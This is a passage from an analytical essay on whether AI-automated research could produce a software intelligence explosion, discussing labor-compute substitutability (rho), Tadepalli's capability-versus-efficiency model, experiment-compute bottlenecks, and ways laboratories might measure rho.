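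That calculation assumes no other bottleneck, so it leaves out any limit from experiment compute. Chan and colleagues discuss that limit separately and call the evidence mixed. Relying on Whitfill and Wu's data, they say a software explosion is not possible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether it does. They also point out that a large training run can take three months or more, which could limit progress even with plenty of chips.

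A thousandfold increase in labor on the same chips speeds up progress tenfold at $\rho = -0.2$ and less than fourfold at $\rho = -0.5$. A tenfold acceleration is therefore consistent with Davidson's range for $\rho$, but not with the lower values that economists usually find.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

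An explosion requires the rates of return for both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random to reflect this uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

His model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers. He states that it does not cover when a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion. The 49 percent is therefore the chance of an explosion if experiments are not the bottleneck, and it would be lower if the model allowed for the possibility that they are.

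### Measuring how well labor replaces compute

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories measure $\rho$ by giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, or more cheaply by varying AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper method could be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey is unlikely to settle much. By the production formula, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 41 percent if $\rho$ is 0 and by 37 percent if it is −0.5, a difference no manager could detect. With a hundred times the labor, however, the pace would be 10 times today's if $\rho$ is 0 and 3.3 times today's if it is −0.5.

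Laboratories can now use AI agents to make changes of that size. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research labor grew by less than that, because the agents started from very little and people were doing most of the work. But a laboratory could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others, give every team the same number of chips for experiments, and compare how many improvements each team found.
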